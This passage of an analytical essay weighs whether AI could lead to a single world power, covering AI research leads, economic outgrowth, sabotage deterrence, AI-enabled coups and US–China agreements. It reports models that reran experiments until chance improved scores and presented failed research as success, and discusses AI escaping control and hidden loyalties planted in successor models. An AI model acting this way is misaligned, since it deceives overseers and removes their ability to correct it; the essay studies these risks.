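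*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) developed the fifth premise. Bostrom argued that if some future invention made mass destruction easy for small groups or advantageous for states, civilisation might need highly effective policing and global governance to survive. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people would establish them in time.

More recently, Bostrom (2024) returned to converging values in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He suggests that technologically advanced societies might come to share values or norms once they had AI advisers and could redesign themselves. He thinks the lack of such convergence so far is only weak evidence against it, because conditions will change so much. That is reasonable, but it also means history offers little evidence in favour. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his assumptions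 about how advanced minds would converge need better support. Bostrom leaves open whether the most powerful civilisations in the cosmos are unified or in conflict.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people. Investors around the world would own shares, and governments would set the rules. The proposal does not call for a singleton, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first such project could become a world government in practice, because its board would control what the AI did. If so, the rules on who may own shares and appoint the board would partly determine who governed the world.

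### Hanson and others who expect many powers

Hanson had argued against a sudden takeover by one AI since at least 2008, when he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he agreed that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, but he did not believe that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else within weeks.

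Hanson argued that intelligence is an average of many abilities, each of which depends on many separate parts, or modules. To become a much better general innovator, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules, while the rest of the world was improving its own. If it sold its improvements, others could build on them. If it kept them secret, it would lose the income it needed to grow. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson compared the idea of one project pulling far ahead to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a single blacksmith forging it and ordering the town to bow down.

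Hanson notes that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. To match everyone else within a year, such a project would have to double its capacity about every four weeks if it began with one ten-thousandth of the world's capacity, but only about every sixteen weeks if it began with a tenth. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a small, isolated team than against a company or government that already controls a large share of AI research.

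Hanson also expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, but progress since 2014 has been faster than he expected. This weakens his argument somewhat, because he based both the argument and the estimate on the view that software improves one module at a time. Developers now train a single network on many tasks, so one improvement in training can raise many abilities. One project might still not leave the others behind, since its rivals can use similar methods.

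In *The One Ruler Obsession*, Hanson suggests that people think of a single ruler too readily. When he asks economics students to propose property rules for a future solar system, roughly a third worry that one person or organisation will take over everything, and about as many propose a single government agency to settle all disputes. He compares them with Friedrich Engels, who predicted in 1844 that competition would divide the world into millionaires and paupers, and proposed concentrating power differently as the remedy. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that somebody must end up in charge, but it does not rebut arguments about how a particular technology would work.

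In *Beware Competent World Govt*, however, Hanson calls a world government "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. He thinks one based on present forms of government would probably not last long. An earlier post on Overcoming Bias predicts that a first attempt would promise too much and, without outside enemies, inspire less loyalty than nations do.

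Hanson also worries that a world government would decay, as old software and empires do. Newer programs and states can replace those, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. Better methods of governing, such as his own invention, futarchy, could make one last longer. Under futarchy, voters would choose goals and betting markets would determine which policies are most likely to achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that competition may have been so common in the past partly because governments were not competent enough to replace it. If so, the long survival of separate powers is weak evidence that they will survive better government.

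Others argue that power could remain divided, without predicting that it will. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios with powerful AI arriving soon end with one AI or one government-backed project in control, and asks readers to take decentralised scenarios more seriously. Christiano went further in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, though he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in abilities could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI would differ from other technologies, and he thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's.

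## Whether a lead in AI could give one actor control of the world

To control the world through AI, a government or company would first need better models than its rivals. It would then have to use them to speed up AI research so that its lead grew, turn that lead into wealth or weapons that nobody could match, and use these to make everyone else obey. Bostrom compresses these steps into the premise that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up. An actor that completed only some of the steps might become very powerful, but it would not be a singleton.

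### How far ahead the leaders are

In October 2026 no laboratory had a clear lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability from the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of these open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts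 it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also indicate how far China is behind the United States. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data from May is Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, has 153.5, so China was at least five months behind. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the estimate is rough.

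Comparisons of public models probably understate the lead, because companies don't release their newest models right away. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has an internal model well ahead of its best public one on the measure it published in November. Even so, the known gaps are a matter of months.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

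A lead of a few months would matter little if research continued at a steady pace. The case for a decisive lead relies on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction, but that no AI yet designed its own successor without human help.

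The most striking sign of a speed-up comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published the errors that 13 of its models made in predicting OpenAI's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The error measure fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

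AI-driven research could produce such a bend in the curve, but so could a recovery from earlier failures. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up quickly because it had unused computing power. Mowshowitz notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that pretraining error leaves out those stages. The fast period covers less than a year at one company, which is too little to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-off catch-up.

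Broader measures also show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist looks at the leading companies separately and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have benefited from the same human innovation at different times. OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, but Anthropic still caught up, which also counts against the idea that a lead reinforces itself.

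*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of AI models' ability to do AI research. Two models each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and presented the scores misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the human method did better but still fell short of it.

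The AI company Prime Intellect likewise found that none of its autonomous research runs produced a fundamentally new method. These experiments are good evidence that the feedback loop was not yet complete, but they don't help much in predicting when it might be. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

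### When a small lead grows

Faster research widens a lead only under certain conditions. Suppose AI takes a year to double in ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After a little over 23 months, the leader has completed five doublings, while a rival that started four months later has completed two. If every doubling instead takes a year, the leader stays about 26 per cent ahead. If each doubling takes longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, the leader's percentage lead shrinks.

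Parts of research that AI cannot speed up also limit the gain. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for experiments, an AI that does the first part instantly makes the project only ten times as fast. More computing power could shorten the wait, but somebody has to make the chips and supply the electricity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, raises the same difficulty for the whole economy, where a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back everything else. He concludes that unprecedented growth in world output, of more than 30 per cent a year, is plausible at some time before 2100 but far from certain.

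### Outgrowing everyone else

A country with a growing lead in AI might become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how. Economies today grow at a roughly constant percentage, so if two of them grow equally fast, their relative size does not change. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought represents this with the equation

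*Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y* is output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so the larger economy grows faster. If two countries begin with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.1, they first grow at 20 and 10 per cent a year. After four years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, and the larger country's share of the total has risen from 67 to 86 per cent. After 4.9 years it is 98 per cent. The equation makes output infinite after five years, which is impossible, so it can describe an economy only until physical limits slow it down.

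Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. If the United States kept a quarter of world output and the other countries traded with one another, they would together form the larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that when everyone has the same technology, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

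Forethought thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output on its own, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one third to eight thirds, the share would be 73 per cent. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates the eightfold rise took from about 1500 to 1870 and ended at only 9 per cent of world output. The United States overtook Britain soon afterwards, using much the same machines.

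A country that has the technology to itself can start with less than half of world output and still come to produce nearly all of it. The following calculation is ours, not Forethought's. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and is multiplied by 1.30 ÷ 1.03 each year. Its share of world output passes half in just under five years and reaches 99 per cent after about 24. But if the others match its growth after one year, its share stops rising at about 30 per cent. The table gives the final share for other growth rates and lengths of lead.

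| Leader's growth per year | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 5-year lead | 10-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 52% | 77% |
| 100% | 39% | 56% | 90% | 99.6% |

The duration of the lead therefore matters as much as the growth rate. With the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured, growth of 30 per cent a year would take the leader from 25 to only 26 per cent, but output that doubled every month would take it to 84 per cent. The lag in models may also understate the leader's advantage, since a rival that copies a model in four months might need years to build comparable factories and robots.

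### Why others might catch up

Forethought thinks the strongest objection to its argument is that others can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, whereas others can study its products, hire its engineers or steal its files. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and the announcement alone made the model much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. If a company sells access to a model, foreign developers can also train their own models on its answers.

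Commercial rivalry would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. In Forethought's example, workers in Germany follow an American AI's instructions to make better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

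To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make its country poorer in the short run. It has some means of doing so. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive was keeping Claude Fable 5 from the public. The United States and its allies have also restricted sales of AI chips to China. But to outgrow the world, a government would have to keep such controls in place for years and extend them to robots, machine tools and whatever else the AI invented.

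Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but they still need chips to run it. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same AI researcher. Open-weight models therefore protect other countries much better against a lead in software than against a lead in hardware.

The members of a bloc would also have reason to hesitate because a majority of them could later exclude the rest. If a hundred people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. The first reply is doubtful over a long period because ideologies change.

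Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop others copying it, and does not know whether any country would make that effort. Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after others had learned everything it knew. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, unless arriving first gave it a special advantage.

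### From wealth to control

A country with 99 per cent of world output would not necessarily control the rest. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot set North Korea's taxes or stop it from making nuclear weapons. North Korea is partly protected by having China as a neighbour. A small state in a world with one giant economy would have no such protection, but its own weapons might be enough to keep it independent.

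The leader would have to disable those weapons or defend itself against them. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this completely, because governments can disconnect the computers that control missiles from any network. Even a small failure rate would probably leave a large arsenal with some usable warheads. Suppose a state has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average, six warheads would survive. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is about 0.2 per cent, and the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per warhead for an even chance of disabling them all.

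Attempts to stop individual warheads might not succeed or fail independently. One flaw in a command system could disable an entire arsenal, and a reliable missile defence could make the surviving warheads useless. AI might find such a flaw or design such a defence, but nobody could test either in a real nuclear war beforehand, so even a leader confident of success would be risking its own cities. Unless the leader could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation, nuclear-armed states could probably keep their independence even after their share of the world economy had shrunk to almost nothing, and the leader would not be a singleton.

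### Threats to sabotage the leader

Rivals might act before the leader was strong enough to threaten them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would disable any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival a monopoly on power. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If the leader kept control of a much stronger AI, it could dominate the others, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. A rival would therefore have a reason to intervene either way. Its options would range from cyberattacks and cutting cables to missile strikes on data centres.

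This resembles the old practice of allying against the strongest state, but it may not need an alliance. The states that opposed Qin had to fight together to stop it, whereas a single state might be able to wreck a data centre, though each could still leave the risk to another. AI projects are also easy targets at present. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

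Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation object that a state which stops its project loses the same thing as a state whose project others destroy, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt uses resources worth 20. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, trying is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 20. This is more than the zero the state gets by stopping unless *p* is at least 0.8, so sabotage alone deters it only if sabotage is very reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down, because protecting the project would take money and time, and that rivals could escalate if the state carried on. The reply is reasonable, but it means that much of the deterrence comes from the fear of war.

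Another dispute is over when a rival should act, since AI research becomes automated gradually and gives no signal as clear as a nuclear attack. David Abecassis argues that the decisive phase might last only days or weeks, too short for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to last months to years. They add that threats can work without an exact threshold, as when American generals leave open which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response.

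*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability also requires every side to be able to observe and disable the others' projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable. Better security, which a company would want anyway to protect its models from theft, could therefore raise the risk of war.

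Delaney estimates how likely this kind of deterrence is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as its rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it delays the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives deterrence about a 25 per cent chance of working. On the same figures, there is a 28 per cent chance that China expects to lose its power but does not cause such a delay, and a 17 per cent chance that China causes the delay but the United States presses on. The numbers are personal judgements, but they suggest that deterrence by sabotage is a real but unreliable obstacle to a singleton.

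### Who the leader could be

The argument differs for a state, a company, a small group and an AI system. A state has an army, can control exports and can punish people who leak secrets, but its businesses want to sell abroad. A company can coordinate its own actions more easily, but has almost none of a state's other advantages. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion worth. If the company's share doubled every month, it would own more than everyone else after nine months. Forethought first expected such equipment to double about once a year, so that passing $400 trillion would take almost nine years. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, but still thought a company was less likely to succeed than a country. The company's own government would have plenty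 of time and strong reasons to step in.

A small group could avoid that problem by taking over the government. Davidson studies the risk that a few people might use superhuman AI to seize power over a country, or even the world. Today's rulers need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, but obedient machines could replace both. Forethought thinks such a group would be more willing than an elected government to sacrifice trade for dominance. The group would still face foreign powers with nuclear weapons.

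The AI itself could also end up in control. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this especially likely if AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. In Owen and Bye's experiment, models presented failed research as a success, which illustrates why supervision would be difficult. An AI that escaped control would need factories and electricity as much as a government would. The spread of models makes it harder for one state to dominate, but it might help an AI. If many countries ran copies of the same system with the same goals, the copies could cooperate across borders while their owners remained rivals.

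OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining error, and cross each one only once they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If all the leading laboratories kept to such limits, none could use a period of very fast research to gain a large lead over the others.

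### How this route relates to the historical trend

A singleton formed through a lead in AI would have little to do with the long growth of polities. Villages and kingdoms merged over thousands of years because conquerors could reach, defeat and govern their neighbours. A lead in AI would depend on how fast research speeds up and how fast rivals copy the results, and historical atlases contain no evidence about either. Taagepera's date of about 3800 for a single polity is therefore no reason to think that such a lead will come late, or at all.

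Past mergers of states do affect the starting position. At the growth rates in the example above, a country that began with 1 per cent of world output would need about 39 years to reach 99 per cent, compared with 24 for one that began with 25 per cent. Large states can also afford more data centres. Past mergers would therefore shorten this route, but they would not be the reason an actor took it.

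History offers better evidence about technological leads than about the trend itself. European states built their empires with guns, steamships and telegraphs, but other peoples learned to use the same technology, and the empires broke up. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years by copying a design that spies had passed to it. The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm everyone else, but whoever leads in AI might choose differently, or might have less time to act.

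## How AI changes the reach of government and the enforcement of agreements

Even if no country outgrows the rest, AI could enlarge states by making distant places easier to govern. Taagepera and Nemčok trace past jumps in the size of states to faster messages, but greater speed can add little now that messages are instant. They write in *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, a chapter of their 2024 book, that growth also depended on skill in delegating power.

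A telegraph cable linked Britain to India in 1870, and the British Empire kept growing for another fifty years. Yet according to another chapter, *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, it stayed above half its maximum size for only 110 years. That is about as long as the empire of the Xiongnu, nomads who ruled the steppe north of China two thousand years earlier. Governments based in Europe ruled 64 per cent of the world's land in 1925 and rule 21 per cent now, most of it in Siberia.

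A government that can send messages instantly still has to find out what is happening, get its decisions carried out, and keep its officials and soldiers loyal.

### Information and administration

Governments often know little about distant places because the people who report to them have reasons to lie. In China in 1958, local officials under pressure to show success claimed harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain on the basis of these claims, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. A government can now use AI to estimate harvests from satellite images without relying on local officials.

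Secret police have had too few people to read and listen to everything. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, a world government would need about 45 million employees. AI can transcribe calls, read messages in most languages and recognise faces, so a much smaller staff could do the same work.

Watching more people also produces more false alarms. Suppose a world government ruled eight billion people, and one in 100,000 was plotting against it. If its software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or a hundred for each of the 80,000 plotters. Human investigators could not follow up that many cases, but AI investigators might. Even with good information, a government can still lose control. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protests of 1989, and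 the East German government fell anyway.

Governments also lose control between giving an order and seeing it carried out. Suppose there is one local official for every 1,000 people, each supervisor oversees ten subordinates, and each level of supervision loses a tenth of what remains of the government's intention. A country of 80 million people needs five levels, so about 59 per cent survives. A world state of eight billion needs only two more levels, and 48 per cent survives. If AI let each supervisor oversee a hundred subordinates, the world state would need four levels and 66 per cent would survive, more than in the smaller country without AI.

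These numbers are invented, but the number of levels always grows much more slowly than the population. India already governs 1.4 billion people, more than lived on Earth in 1850. Administration is therefore probably not the main obstacle to a world state, and better administration alone would not produce one.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

The need for loyal subordinates is a harder limit on a government's reach. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, ran the government of some 300 million people in India, and most of the soldiers there were Indian. In February 1946, sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay, and the mutiny spread to other ports. The British government learned of it almost at once, but it could not make the sailors obey just by getting the news quickly. Britain, exhausted by the Second World War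 and less sure of its Indian forces, left eighteen months later.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a ruler could remove this limit by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems built to obey one person. Strikes would then achieve little, because machines would do the strikers' work. Forethought does not think AI will be this obedient by default, since many people will press for military and government systems that follow the law. But it expects leaders to push for systems that put their own orders first, and thinks they could succeed if tension with a rival led an army to rush AI into use.

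A plotter could also work in secret. The head of an AI company might order its models to build a hidden loyalty to the plotter into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into its successor, until armies were using systems that would join a coup. The plotter would not need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions kept other forces from intervening.

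Obedient machines could also make conquered territory cheaper to hold. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of twenty soldiers or police per thousand inhabitants, which means 160 million for eight billion people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 160 million robots round the clock would cost about $25 trillion a year at $18 an hour, roughly a fifth of world output, and $1.4 trillion at $1 an hour, a little over 1 per cent. No robot can yet replace a soldier, and these figures exclude the cost of replacing robots that rebels destroy, but an empire with such machines could afford garrisons that no past empire could have paid for.

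If AI could replace both workers and the people who repress them, it would weaken Wendt's argument that rule by force eventually fails. Half-hearted subjects are hard to control only while the ruler needs their work or needs other people to repress them.

A coup gives its plotters control of one country, but Forethought points out that if that country led in AI and came to dominate the others, the plotters could end up controlling the world. The danger of a coup could also keep the world divided, because governments would have a new reason not to hand their weapons to a common authority that a few people might capture.

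Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose a coup involves ten units, each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and the coup fails if three or more refuse. If the units decide independently, it fails about 62 per cent of the time. If all ten run the same AI system, they all obey or all refuse, and the coup fails only 30 per cent of the time.

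### Treaties that governments can check

AI could help governments unite by consent if it made cheating easier to detect. In the earlier example of two armed states, a state gained 3 if both disarmed and 2 if it kept its weapons, but lost 200 if it disarmed while the other cheated. It had to be more than 99.5 per cent sure of the other to disarm. Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the state to rearm and return to the stand-off. If it is only 90 per cent sure of the other, disarming is worth

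0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × [2*d* − 200(1 − *d*)]

This is more than 2 if *d* is above about 0.955. Good inspection can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust.

AI could improve inspection by comparing more satellite images, shipping records and sensor readings than any human team could review. It might also help address the old objection that inspectors learn military secrets. Two governments could jointly build an AI inspector, let it examine a site, receive only a yes or no on whether the site complies, and then erase the inspector. Each government would have to be sure the other had not given the inspector a hidden loyalty, which Forethought thinks could be very difficult to detect.

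Treaties about AI itself need inspectors inside laboratories, because a model is a file that anyone can copy and hide. A limited version of such inspection is beginning in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Admitting independent evaluators is a much smaller concession than admitting a rival government's inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed this access, also wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and acknowledges that China's cooperation will be hard to get.

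Better inspection would not necessarily bring a world state closer. If governments could reliably check each other, they could end an arms race by treaty and keep their sovereignty, so they would need a common authority less.

Negotiators can also use AI to draft texts and look for trades that suit both sides, but drafting seldom holds up an agreement. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes how China and the United States took more than a year to agree on one simple statement about AI and nuclear weapons. Part of the difficulty for China was that talks with Washington on the subject would expose its differences with Russia.

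Later governments may break even a good agreement. Two states could try to prevent this by giving an AI system the power to shut down any data centre that violated their treaty. The treaty would be little more binding than before if either state could switch the system off. A system that neither could switch off would be an authority above both states, but it would not be a singleton unless it could also control matters such as taxation and territory.

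### What China and the United States have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, these talks ended with the change of American president. The statement on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima later in 2024 was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the summit of September 2026.

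| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written in both governments' summaries |
| September 2026 | Communication channel for AI incidents | Written in both governments' summaries |
| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Written in China's summary, but still to be concluded |
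| September 2026 | Early warnings and shared information about AI risks | Discussed by officials before the summit |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Reported by the US Treasury Secretary |

China's text of the September outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. The American text is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The early warnings appear only in press accounts of the preparatory talks, such as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

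The November agreement is less certain. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions", which would cover far less. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

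Such a promise would be hard to verify, since an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer really approved a strike. It would also do little to prevent a coup, because a dictator who personally commanded an army of robots would satisfy a rule that requires only one human to be involved.

The incident channel is useful even if the two countries never move closer politically. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link for emergencies since 1963, and it has helped them coexist as rivals. Competition over AI continued during the Shenzhen talks. That week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries.

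### Many governments, one AI system

A singleton might also form without conquest or a treaty, if many governments came to rely on the same AI system for their decisions. In November 2026, AI executives disagreed over whether people should give AI such power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and his 2024 essay describing a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, opposed any "handover" of society. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

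Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also said Axios had blurred the difference between governing society and completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated position.

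The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car, but much of government consists of tasks, such as assessing taxes, rationing hospital beds and planning budgets. Officials who delegated all of these would have little left to decide. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance or politics. Officials might then keep the legal right to overrule an AI system but be unable to tell when they should.

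Delegating decisions to AI would not by itself unite the world. If the United States relied on one company's AI and China on another's, the two countries could remain as divided as before. Even two copies of the same system might oppose each other in a border dispute if each worked for its own government, just as lawyers from the same school argue against each other in court.

The copies would form a singleton only if they pursued common goals regardless of their governments' instructions, settled such disputes among themselves, and could stop any government from replacing them. They could run in different countries, since Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents. A developer could create common goals by planting a hidden loyalty, and training might produce them by accident. Governments might gradually lose the power to replace the system. A ministry can change supplier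 fairly easily while it still employs people who know the work, but this becomes much harder once they have left and the army depends on the same system.

### Encryption, small groups and attacks on the centre

AI and related technologies could also make large states harder to govern. Encryption, one of the obstacles Bostrom mentions, is easy to strengthen. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it, so ten more bits multiply an eavesdropper's work by about a thousand while adding almost nothing to the user's. Even AI that can read most languages must decrypt a message before reading it.

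Governments can get around encryption by hacking people's phones, putting cameras in their rooms or banning private encryption. AI may also find flaws in encryption methods. Governments also need encryption themselves, because without it an enemy could send orders to their drones. Encryption therefore protects dissidents mainly where people can own devices that the government does not control.

Powerful models could also help small groups resist a large state. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will spread to competitors' models and eventually to open ones, so that fewer people could disrupt a government's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. The post is concerned with coups, but such disruption could also help a province break away. Attacks that need fewer people should help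 separatists more than would-be world rulers, because a province only has to stop the capital from governing it, while people who seize power must also be able to govern afterwards.

Fear of small groups could extend the reach of government. Tsinghua CISS warns that individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. If one of them caused an epidemic, many people might accept much closer surveillance, and governments might agree to share it.

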